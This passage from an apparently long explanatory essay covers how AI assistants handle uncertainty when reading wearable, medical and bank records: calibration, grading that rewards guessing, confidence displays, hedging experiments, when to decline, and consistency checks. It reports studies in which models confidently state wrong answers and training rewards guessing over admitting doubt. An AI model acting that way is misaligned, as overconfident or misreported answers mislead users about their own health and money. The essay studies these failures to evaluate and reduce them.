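The remedy is to check *calibration within groups*, comparing confidence with accuracy separately for each kind of user. In the example, the assistant is underconfident by 4 points for people who kept their device and overconfident by 40 points for switchers. But the overseer has to know which groups to examine. If one in ten users in every age group has switched devices, accuracy is 90% in each age group and the assistant appears calibrated.

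Checking every possible group isn't practical either. Ten yes-or-no facts about each user define 1,024 groups, more than the number of users in the example. Small groups also give noisy results. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, its measured accuracy in a group of 20 labelled users has a standard error of about 7 points, so an overseer who examines hundreds of such groups will find some that look badly miscalibrated by chance. A stricter standard called *multicalibration* requires calibration across a large collection of overlapping groups. Someone still has to choose the collection, and it can include only groups that can be defined from the recorded data. If the export doesn't say which device took each reading, the overseer can't group the users who switched devices.

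### Hard questions and long reasoning

Tests of stated confidence mostly find that it is too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and were underconfident on easy ones, as people are. A weak response to difficulty is enough to produce this pattern, because confidence then stays too high when accuracy falls and too low when accuracy rises.

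One of the six tests resembles the longevity assessment that Fowler requested. A model is given a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and estimates how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The actual probability comes from American life tables. For the one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the actual chance was 9.6%. Across all margins, the reasoning models' average confidence was 53.5%, close to the actual chance of 54.2%. The other models' average confidence was 66.5%, compared with an actual chance of 52.8%. Even a perfect result wouldn't mean that a model could assess an individual, since the life tables describe the average person of that age and sex.

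Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion about reasoning models in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. They tested four models from late 2024 and early 2025 and found that confidence was often above 85% even for wrong answers. They also varied how much two of the models reasoned. On graduate-level science questions, more reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8% and reduced the ECE by 5.5%. On obscure factual questions, it barely raised accuracy and made calibration worse. On questions that the models got wrong however long they reasoned, the ECE rose by 7 points for OpenAI's o3-mini and 2 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

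These results are compatible because a model can estimate a lifespan by reasoning from roughly remembered mortality rates, but it can't reason its way to a fact it never learned. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reports a similar finding from asking models how confident experts are in statements about climate and health. Longer reasoning made the models more overconfident, while letting them search for evidence raised accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%. A biased watch reading is probably more like a fact the model never learned, because the treadmill result that would correct it isn't in the record. Longer reasoning may therefore only make the model more confident in the wrong number.

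The closest test to personal records used patients' questions about radiology reports. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) generated 2,000 such questions from 200 real reports and had three older models answer them and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The study found clinically significant misinformation in 131 answers. GPT-4o mini rated its confidence at 8 or higher for 93.8% of its serious errors, Grok 4 for 100%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 61.5%. A high rating therefore doesn't rule out a serious error. The ratings could still be useful, depending on how often the models gave equally high ratings to their correct answers.

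### Rewards for guessing

Part of the overconfidence comes from training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training on text, but less so after *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which a model is rewarded for good answers. They argue that the way developers grade models encourages guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", any guess that might be right scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed grade answers this way, as does *WearableQA*.

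They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 90% means a penalty of 9. (For 75%, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

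The change can alter which model looks better. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports how two of its models did on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last column shows their scores with the 1-point penalty.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score per 100 questions, no penalty | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
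| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

A penalty discourages only guesses that the model gives a low probability of being right. If a model is 95% confident that someone's fitness improved, when the apparent gain really came from a new watch, even the 9-point penalty won't stop it from answering.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the reward directly in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, using a model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 20,000 questions with supporting paragraphs, and removed some of the paragraphs so that the evidence was incomplete. One version, rewarded only for correct answers, reached 63.0% accuracy. Its ECE of 0.37, Brier score of 0.37 and AUROC of 0.50 are what a model with that accuracy would get if it always claimed to be 100% certain.

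The reward for the other version subtracted the Brier penalty:

reward = a − (q − a)²

If an answer's chance of being right is p, the best confidence to state is q = p, and the expected reward is then p². A worse answer therefore earns a lower expected reward, even if the model could predict its failure more accurately. The version trained with this penalty was almost as accurate, at 62.1%, and its ECE was only 0.03. On six other sets of questions, its ECE rose to 0.21, which was still better than 0.46 for the version without the penalty and 0.40 for the original model. Calibration learned on one kind of question thus carried over only partly to others, so a developer who trains an assistant on exam questions can't assume that its confidence will be as well calibrated on heart-rate data.

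*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that this kind of training has little variety to reward when a model's stated confidence starts out clustered in a narrow range. Teaching the model to use a wider range before this training improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

Current models differ greatly in how readily they guess. In September, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered more factual questions correctly than Claude Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%). But it also attempted an answer to more of the questions it didn't get right (72.6% against 63.6%), and the two changes cancelled out in the overall score. On a revised set of questions, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right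 minus the percentage wrong, it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it failed to answer correctly. For Gemini 4 Carbon, that share is 4%. A low share doesn't require much knowledge, since a model with only 1.7 billion parameters has one of the lowest, at 8%. These questions test recalled facts, so the results are only indirect evidence of how the models handle a user's own data.

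### A radiology test that scores confidence

RadLE 2.0 tests diagnosis from medical images and penalizes confident errors. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India gave 200 cases to 16 models and a panel of radiologists, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Each model had to name a diagnosis and rate its confidence from 0 to 4, or say "I don't know". On the main score, RadLE-C, a high-confidence answer earns full points if it is right and loses the same number if it is wrong, while declining to answer scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

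The ranking by accuracy was different: Gemini 3 Pro came first among the models and nearly matched the radiologists. The gap was much larger in the first version of the test, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), where radiologists were right 83% of the time and the best model about 30%. The RadLE 2.0 team says several models would have scored much higher if they had declined to answer more often. Open-weight models and models trained for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

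RadLE-C exposes harmful guesses better than plain accuracy does, but it doesn't measure calibration. Suppose an answer at a given confidence level gains s points if right and loses s if wrong. If its probability of being right is p, its expected score is s × (2p − 1). When p is above 50%, this is positive and grows with s. If every confidence level works this way, a model with a 60% chance of being right does best by claiming maximum confidence. The score therefore rewards a model for declining to answer when it is more likely wrong than right, but unlike the Brier score, it doesn't reward the model for accurately reporting 60% confidence. Like other benchmark totals, it also can't show whether a model keeps making the same mistake.

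### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* can work without asking the assistant for its confidence at all. It builds a range from the assistant's past errors. Suppose an overseer has treadmill results for nine people whose VO2 max an assistant has estimated from watch data. Subtracting each estimate from the treadmill result gives these errors, in order:

−2, 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 12

A tenth person gets an estimate of 34.8 and takes no treadmill test. If this person comes from the same population as the other nine, their error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It has a one in ten chance of being the lowest and a one in ten chance of being the highest, so there is an 80% chance that it lies between −2 and 12. Adding those limits to the estimate gives a range of 32.8 to 46.8. The range extends much further up than down because the treadmill results showed that the watch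 tends to read low.

A more common version ignores the signs of the errors. For n labelled people and coverage c, it takes the k-th smallest error, where k is (n + 1) × c rounded up, and extends the range by that amount in both directions. Here k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest error is 9, so the range is 25.8 to 43.8. This range has the same guarantee but is wider and doesn't show the direction of the bias. A 95% range needs at least 19 labelled people with this method.

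The guarantee holds however the assistant works and however good it is, because a poor assistant gets wider ranges. But it requires the labelled people to be like the new ones. Data from nine fit volunteers are a poor guide to the errors for a sedentary user, whose watch may err by less or in the other direction. A software update that changes the watch's estimates can also invalidate the range until the overseer collects new labels.

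Even when the samples match, the 80% is an average over the different groups of nine people the overseer could have tested. The true coverage of the limits from any one group has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. With 999 people, it would be just over 1 point. The 80% is also an average over users, so coverage can be much lower for some groups. In the earlier example, ranges that contained the true value for 850 of the 900 people with one device and 50 of the 100 switchers would meet a 90% guarantee. The overseer could calculate separate ranges for switchers, but would need labelled switchers and would first have to identify device changes as a problem.

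### When every answer shares the same wrong assumption

Each of these corrections depends on labels. Probes and calibration rewards need graded answers, and conformal prediction needs measured errors. The labels also have to come from outside the record. If an overseer treats the watch's own readings as the truth, a 95% range will contain the next reading about 95% of the time but may miss the treadmill result for most fit wearers.

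Without such labels, an assistant's confidence mostly reflects how well the answer follows from its assumptions. In the earlier example, the assistant counts both $3,000 of card purchases and the $3,000 payment that covered them, so it reports $6,000 of spending. The addition is correct, the tokens may have high probabilities, and checking the sum will confirm it. If the assistant is 98% sure of its arithmetic, but its rule for card payments suits only half of all users and always gives a wrong total for the rest, the chance that a given user's total is right is 0.98 × 0.5 = 49%.

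The 98% may be a fair estimate of how likely the arithmetic is to be correct, and nothing in the calculation would lower it to 49%. An overseer could find the 49% figure by working out a few hundred users' true spending from their statements. There is no equivalent record for checking an assessment of how healthy someone's heart is.

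## How should an assistant tell the user what is uncertain?

Suppose the assistant in the spending example could work out that its total had a 49% chance of being right. If it told the user only "49%", the user wouldn't know whether to recheck the addition, link another account or throw the total away. Nearly all the doubt comes from the rule for card payments, and linking the card would remove that doubt.

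An answer about personal records can be wrong because the data is bad, the calculation is wrong, or the interpretation doesn't follow from the result. Suppose the data has a 60% chance of being sound, the calculation 98%, and the interpretation 85%. If these are independent, the chance that all three are sound is 0.60 × 0.98 × 0.85, or about 50%. If the data were 98% likely to be sound and the calculation 60%, the total would be the same, but the user would need someone to redo the calculation rather than a better measurement.

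### What the assistant can know

Many problems with the data are visible in the record. An assistant can count the days that have readings, find the date of the last sync, list the devices and check whether two of them recorded the same steps, much as AskWearables does for every result. It should report only the findings that could change the answer. Measurement error is harder to report because it doesn't show in the readings, so an estimate of it has to come from a study of the device.

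Medical records also contain doubts that doctors have written down, and models tend to lose them. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tested how well three models preserved uncertainty when they summarized or revised 1,200 clinical documents. The models kept the original level of uncertainty less than half the time. They turned about two in five of the statements they retained into definite claims, and more cautious instructions helped only slightly. If a doctor writes "possible early arthritis", an assistant should quote the phrase instead of paraphrasing it.

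Tested code can remove most of the doubt about the arithmetic, so a confidence figure for it is of little use. The user needs to know the choices behind the calculation, such as the dates, the readings left out and the rule applied. A note such as "Average of 26 nights in November; four nights had no data" lets an overseer repeat the calculation. "Payments to your own credit card count as transfers" does the same for a spending total, and gives the user a chance to object.

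Interpretation is the hardest of the three to judge because it depends on evidence from outside the record. An assistant should name the comparison group or study it relies on and point out when the user differs from the people in it. But models may overstate that evidence. According to Times Higher Education's *AI research summaries ‘exaggerate findings’, study warns*, GPT-4o's summaries of research were nine times as likely as the original abstracts to contain generalized conclusions, and Llama 3.3's were 39 times as likely. Summaries were about twice as likely to generalize when models were told to be faithful to the source as when they were simply told to summarize. Those models are at least about two years old, but the result is a good reason to report facts a reader can check, such as "35 adults, mostly fit", instead of writing "research shows".

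### How people respond to doubt

Users often can't tell how uncertain a model is about its answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people questions with answers and explanations from three older models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' estimates had AUROCs of only 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance.

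In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. The phrase "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence in the answers. Longer explanations raised it but didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers then selected the responses in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In that subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately.

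However, the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions became no more accurate, probably because they had no better answer than the model's. On the questions where they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Someone who doubts a heart grade is in a similar position unless the assistant suggests how to find out more.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested the effect of hedging on 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw AI answers, half of which were correct, and all could search the web. In one group, half of the AI answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". This group agreed with the AI 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% in a group that saw no hedges, and answered 72.8% of questions correctly, compared with 63.9%. Impersonal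 phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had smaller effects that could be due to chance. People who saw no AI answers were right 74.2% of the time.

The table breaks down the participants' accuracy by whether the AI was right, using estimates from an exploratory analysis in *I’m Not Sure, But…*

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Plain answer, group that saw no hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
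| Plain answer, group that saw some hedges | 92.9% | 43.6% |
| First-person hedge, same group | 89.2% | 52.0% |

The researchers placed the hedges at random, regardless of whether the answer was wrong. In the group that saw both kinds of answer, a hedge lowered accuracy by 3.7 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. Hedging therefore helped only when the answer had more than about a 31% chance of being wrong (3.7/(3.7 + 8.4)). The estimates have wide margins of error, but they suggest that an assistant that is right nine times in ten would lower accuracy by hedging at random, so it has to hedge the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

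Later studies used confidence scores from real models, with disappointing results. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, others a score for each reasoning step, and others colour highlighting on uncertain words. Accuracy was between 62% and 65% in these groups and 66% in a group that saw no uncertainty information, a difference that could be due to chance.

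Showing uncertainty by highlighting words raised people's agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Showing scores for each step cut the share of questions on which people clicked a link from 56% to 32%, and web searches fell too. A detailed display of uncertainty may make people feel that the answer has already been checked. But Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately didn't select for good scores, and models like the one they used are often overconfident when wrong, so the study can't show how people would respond to accurate scores.

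### Numbers or words

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of showing confidence. In interviews, most of the eight participants preferred percentages because percentages seemed exact, but the participants disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

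The researchers then showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Changing the confidence indicator from low to high raised the answer's perceived accuracy only from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. People initially trusted percentages least and plain "high" or "low" labels most, though more trust isn't necessarily better. They rated right answers only slightly above wrong ones (3.78 against 3.63). One of the wrong answers gave a starting dose for a blood pressure drug that was five times too high.

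Participants' trust fell by 1.4 points after they learned that an answer was wrong and rose by 0.5 after they learned that it was right. It fell most when the wrong answer had come with high confidence. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable. That would protect the product's reputation, but users can't tell which answers need checking if the assistant understates its confidence in all of them.

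*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) found that people broadly agree on the probabilities that phrases such as "highly likely" stand for, and that most models interpret them similarly. Using the phrases correctly is harder for models. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists the average probability that went with each of GPT-4o's phrases on a set of science questions. "Pretty sure" averaged 1.00, "I think" 0.71 and "almost certain" 0.68, so a reader who trusted "almost certain" more than "I think" would have been misled. This is one older model on one test, but developers should check which probabilities their own model's phrases correspond to before users rely on them.

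Giving a measurement as a range in its own units avoids some of this ambiguity. "A laboratory test would probably give between 29 and 53" can't mean that the assistant has already checked. But Kim and colleagues note that even experts often misread numerical uncertainty, so ranges can be misunderstood too.

### Choosing a warning

The table compares five ways to handle a VO2 max reading of 35 from a watch.

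| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." | Identical under right and wrong answers |
| Specific caveat | "This watch often reads low in fit people." | Leaves the size of the error open |
| Range | "A laboratory test would probably give 29 to 53." | Needs measured errors from similar people |
| Abstention | "These records can't support a grade for your heart." | Can withhold useful findings |
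| Next measurement | "A treadmill test would show whether your fitness is low." | May cost more than the result is worth |

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found general disclaimers in 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions in 2022 and in 0.97% by 2025. It recommends requiring disclaimers and adapting them to the severity of the case.

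Evidence on whether a fixed disclaimer helps is mixed. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer logic questions from a law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered once alone and again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. A reminder to verify the advice made people better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice on the logic questions, but not on the bean estimates. Highlighting uncertain words, or leaving out the final answer, mostly made people rely less on advice, good or bad.

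Each participant answered only four questions, too few to learn to ignore a reminder. Bo and colleagues warn that the effect might not last because of *alarm fatigue*, the tendency to stop noticing warnings that usually turn out to be unfounded. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, 100 had switched devices, so a device warning under every answer would be irrelevant to 900 of them. If the assistant showed the warning only when the record contained a switch, 100 people would see it, and half of them would have a wrong answer.

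A specific warning should also tell the user how to respond to the uncertainty. *U-Lens* (2026) argues that marking the uncertain parts of a long answer still leaves users to work out which ones matter and what to do about them. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) includes this guidance in its scoring. A generic "please consult a doctor" gets 2 out of 5, naming the source of the uncertainty gets 3, and a 5 requires a suitable next step or an explanation of why the question can't be resolved yet. The rubric is based on its designers' judgment rather than a test of what helps patients.

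Specific warnings have drawbacks too. They may lead people to reject correct answers. In the study by Kim and colleagues, impersonal hedges cut participants' accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1% on questions the AI had answered correctly. First-person hedges made people less willing to use the system, and one participant called it "very non-committal". Warnings can also cause needless worry, since an anxious reader may notice only the 29 in "29 to 53". None of these experiments measured worry or gave people answers about their own bodies, so it is unknown how much needless worry warnings cause.

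### When to refuse

The table of hedged and plain answers also gives a rough threshold for abstaining. Compared with no AI answer, a hedged one raised accuracy by 11.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 12.7 points when the AI was wrong. A hedged answer is therefore better than none if its chance of being right is above 12.7/(12.7 + 11.3), or 53%. By the earlier calculation, a plain answer is better than a hedged one if that chance is above about 69%.

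These thresholds won't apply in other settings. They weight all mistakes equally, and 93% of the people without AI answers searched the web, where a user's own treadmill result can't be found. But the comparison shows that a warning only partly offsets the effect of a wrong answer. If an answer is more likely wrong than right, withholding it is probably better than giving it with a warning.

It is hard to know which answers those are. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) points out that good calibration isn't enough to identify them. Suppose an assistant is right about 900 of 1,000 questions and declines the 200 it is least confident about. If its confidence ranks answers no better than chance, it will withhold about 20 wrong answers and 180 right ones.

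A request for a single health grade is easier to handle, because an assistant can tell from the question alone that it should decline. No agreed definition connects a letter to a set of heart measurements, so an assistant can't be right about the letter, however good its data. Caveats also come too late. Fowler writes in The Philadelphia Inquirer that he "freaked out" at his F and went for a run before he sent the report to his doctor. He asks why the assistants didn't decline to grade him, as they did when he asked at what age he might die.

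Fowler asked for a grade because he wanted to know how he was doing. That was a reasonable question, and his records contained blood pressure and cholesterol results that help answer it. Refusing outright would have withheld those results too, and might have sent him to a less careful product. He also liked using ChatGPT for narrower questions, such as how his activity had changed after he had children. The best response is probably to decline to give a grade and report what the records can support.

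### Rewriting a failing grade

Take a 45-year-old man whose Apple Watch Series 10 estimates his VO2 max at 35. An assistant gives his heart an F, mainly because of that estimate and a rise in his resting heart rate. With invented values for his other results, a better answer would be:

> These records can't support a single grade for your heart, but some of the results are useful. Your blood pressure (118/76 in March) and LDL cholesterol (98 mg/dL) weren't high. Your watch estimates your VO2 max at 35, based on 11 readings in the last 90 days. That would be slightly below average for a man your age, but going by a study of 35 mostly fit adults, a laboratory test would probably give between 29 and 53, a range from poor to excellent. Your resting heart rate rose by 5 beats a minute in the week you changed watches and has been steady since, so the new watch may explain the rise. A VO2 max near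 30 on a treadmill test would confirm that your fitness is low, and one near 45 would contradict it, but you probably don't need the test unless the result would change your training or treatment. At your next appointment, you could ask whether to repeat your cholesterol test and add lipoprotein(a), an inherited risk factor missing from these records. Chest pain or unusual breathlessness needs urgent care, regardless of these results.

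The answer gives a range and doesn't correct the watch's reading. Adding the watch's average error of about 6 would give 41, but the error was smaller among less fit people, so the correction could overstate the fitness of someone who is out of shape. The answer leaves out heart-rate variability because it wouldn't help the man decide anything. For most people, the lipoprotein(a) test is a better next step than the treadmill test, since it takes only a blood sample and could change their treatment.

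The answer is still long, and Steyvers and colleagues found that length alone raises readers' confidence. A developer could show the first paragraph and the range, with the rest one tap away. This design needs testing on people reading their own results, to see whether they understand the range and whether they worry less than they would about an F.

A spending total needs less. Suppose a user has linked a checking account but not a credit card, and the assistant counts the card payment as spending. It could write:

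> Your checking account shows $4,200 of spending in November, including a $3,000 payment to a credit card that isn't linked. Linking the card would replace that payment with your November purchases on it, which could total more or less than $3,000.

### Errors missing from the record

An assistant can report a bias only if it has information about it. It could write the caveat about the unlinked card from the bank record alone, which shows the payment. But it could give the range of 29 to 53 only because Lambe and colleagues had tested the watch against a treadmill.

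Developers have to give the assistant the known errors for each device and measure. This information should include the average error, how much the error varies between people, who was tested and which software the device was running. If the assistant has to search for these figures itself, it may find only the manufacturer's. Apple's figure for the VO2 max bias, for example, was much lower than those from independent studies.

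If nobody has tested a device, the assistant can tell the user that the device's error is unknown. It can't warn the user about a bias that nobody suspects, such as a systematic error in its own analysis that no test has caught. The answer will then include caveats about missing days and a new watch but not about the error that matters most, and even a careful reader may assume the list is complete.

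## Which errors do consistency checks catch?

An overseer can find some errors without knowing any of the right answers. Suppose an assistant reports that a user ran 35 km last week, 45 km the week before and 75 km over the two weeks. The weekly figures add up to 80 km, so at least one of the three figures is wrong. Comparing that sum with the reported total is a *consistency check*, a test of whether answers to related inputs have the relationship that the true answers must have.

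*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) developed the idea into a general method for judging AI systems on questions that people can't answer themselves. The method uses cases where, if the inputs satisfy a known relation P, the true answers must satisfy a known relation Q. In the running example, P is that the two weeks make up the fortnight without overlapping, and Q is that the distances for the two weeks add up to the distance for the fortnight. If a model's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong, but the check doesn't show which. A model can also pass the check with answers that are all wrong.

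### Chess, forecasts and bail

The first system tested was Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. Nobody can say exactly how good a difficult position is, but if a board has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring it can't change who is winning. Leela rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Across 200,000 random positions of this kind, rotating or mirroring the board changed the rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. A targeted search for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling.

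Fluri and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 for forecasts and checked whether they were consistent. The probabilities of an event and its opposite had to add up to 100%, and two wordings of the same question had to get the same answer. Forecasts of a sports record could move in only one direction over the years. Conditional probabilities had to obey Bayes' rule, under which the chance of A given B multiplied by the chance of B equals the chance of B given A multiplied by the chance of A. The table shows the percentage of question sets with a large violation.

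| Check | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to answer the opposite question too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 52.6 | 10.9 | 2.9 |
| Two wordings | 30.8 | 12.5 | 17.3 |
| Movement over the years | 42.0 | 16.0 | not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6 | 58.8 | 68.6 |

When the researchers asked the same question repeatedly, random variation accounted for less than a fifth of the large violations. The last column shows that a fix for one check needn't help with the others. (The rise for Bayes' rule could be chance, since there were only 51 sets of questions.)

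In the legal experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and the researchers then made each suspect's criminal record better or worse. For 78 suspects (5%), the model denied bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. Fluri and colleagues think this rate was low because each case had only a few fields, which let the model apply a simple rule. A simple rule gives consistent decisions even when those decisions are bad.

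### Does consistency predict accuracy?

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) expanded the forecasting test to ten checks and compared the results with what later happened. Models that broke the rule for conditional probabilities more often also had worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For the check on opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions less consistent models tended to be more accurate. A logically valid check can therefore be a poor guide to which model is better.

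Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested how consistently 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, forecast a share's next-day return. In one case, a model gave a 40.00% chance of a small fall and a 38.33% chance of a small rise, but an 81.67% chance that one or the other would happen. Andrews and Sarkar measured such gaps by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. This profit ranged from 0.2% of the stake for gpt-oss-120b to 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. More consistent models were generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, although the models' Brier scores differed much less than their consistency.

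Three details of this study matter for test design. When the researchers asked gpt-oss-120b each question five times, 95% of its answers were identical across all five attempts, so most of its inconsistency was systematic. Asking about all 14 possible events in one message almost eliminated the inconsistency. Testers therefore have to put related questions in separate conversations, as users would. Irrelevant remarks, even "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way," made the model less consistent. Mentioning a gut feeling of 70% or adding a note of optimism had the largest effects, increasing inconsistency about tenfold.

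*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) is more favourable to the models, finding that most already handle simple logical structures, such as mutually exclusive events, reliably. The two results are compatible because gpt-oss-120b's violations were small on average. Together, the results suggest that easy checks will find fewer and fewer errors as models improve.

### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers have used similar checks since 1998 under the name *metamorphic testing*. They change a program's input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then run the program again. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 such checks from earlier research and ran 36 of them on three older models, in about 560,000 tests. The models failed 18% of the tests on average.

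The researchers also had the right answer to each original question, so they could count what the tests missed.

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test passed | 53% | 27% |
| Test failed | 11% | 10% |

The original answer was wrong in about 37% of the tests, and the checks flagged roughly a quarter of those wrong answers (10 of the 37 percentage points). This estimate is rough because the automatic comparison marked some valid answers as wrong. The 11% where a check failed but the original answer was correct aren't all false alarms, since the follow-up answer can be incorrect.

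Cho and colleagues inspected 967 failures by hand and found that 62% were real errors. The most common cause of false alarms was an edit that changed the text too much or too little for the test, such as misspelling "capital" so badly that the word became unreadable. Numerical changes are less prone to this problem, because a program can convert kilometres to miles exactly.

When a consistency check fails, someone still has to find the cause. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that a failed software test normally leads to a specific place in the code, whereas the cause of a language model's failure may lie somewhere in billions of parameters. An assistant that calculates by writing code is easier to diagnose, because an overseer can read the code.

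### Tests for personal records

The same method gives at least eight tests for an assistant that reads wearable, laboratory or bank data.

| Change or comparison | What should happen | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Convert the units | Same answer after converting back | The assistant ignores the unit, or remembers a range in only one unit |
| Shuffle the rows but keep the dates | No change | It takes the last row as the latest, or reads only part of the file |
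| Rename the device but keep its readings | Same totals and averages | Expectations about a brand affect the arithmetic |
| Add an exact copy of the watch's steps as a second feed | Same total | It counts the same steps twice |
| Mention the phone's battery level | No change | Stray numbers in the question influence the answer |
| Change the user's sex when asking for a step total | No change | It answers partly from what is typical for the group |
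| Split a period in two | The parts add up to the whole | It adds something once per answer, or treats gaps differently |
| Compare transactions with balances | Opening balance plus money in, minus money out, equals closing balance | It missed, repeated or reversed a transaction |

The fourth test would probably have caught gpt-oss-120b's double-counted steps in the *AskWearables* study. The model gave the same wrong answer twice, but adding another copy of the watch's steps would have raised its total again.

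The difficult part is deciding which details shouldn't affect the answer. Sex doesn't affect a step total, but it does affect which fitness band a VO2 max reading falls in. Renaming the watch shouldn't change an average, but it should change any warning about that watch's known errors. Andrews and Sarkar also told their model that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning, which is irrelevant to a share price but not to a heart rate. If a relation usually holds but has exceptions, a violation is a reason to look at the case, not proof of an error.

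The bail experiment suggests a further test, in which an overseer can make one result clearly worse, leave the rest of the record unchanged, and check that the assistant's advice doesn't become less urgent. The test needs a measure with only one bad direction, so it works for the number of days with chest pain but not for blood pressure, which can be too high or too low.

Researchers have already tested whether health advice changes with the patient's demographics. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave two models the ChatGPT Health study's asthma case in 16 versions, differing in the patient's race, sex and circumstances. With the exam-style prompt, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16 versions and Claude Opus 4.6 in 7. For the ketoacidosis case, the counts were 16 and 9. Claude's answers varied most when the patient passed on another person's opinion. An overseer would have to repeat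 each version several times to tell the effect of these details from random variation.

Consistent advice can also be wrong. ChatGPT Health usually under-triaged the asthma attack whatever the patient's race or sex, so it would have passed most demographic checks on that case while sending the patient to the wrong place for care.

Most of the tests in the table require the answer to stay the same, so an assistant that ignored the data could pass them. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answered 50% to everything would satisfy three of their ten checks. An overseer therefore also needs tests in which the answer should change. For example, halving every step count should halve the total. Swapping the readings of two signals would expose an assistant that answers from prior expectations, because any correlation it reports should follow the readings rather than the labels.

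### Constant and proportional errors

Splitting a period exposes one kind of bias completely and misses another completely. Let T₁ and T₂ be the true totals for two separate weeks, so that the true total for the fortnight is T₁ + T₂. Suppose every answer equals the truth plus a constant b. The two weekly answers then add up to

(T₁ + b) + (T₂ + b) = T₁ + T₂ + 2b

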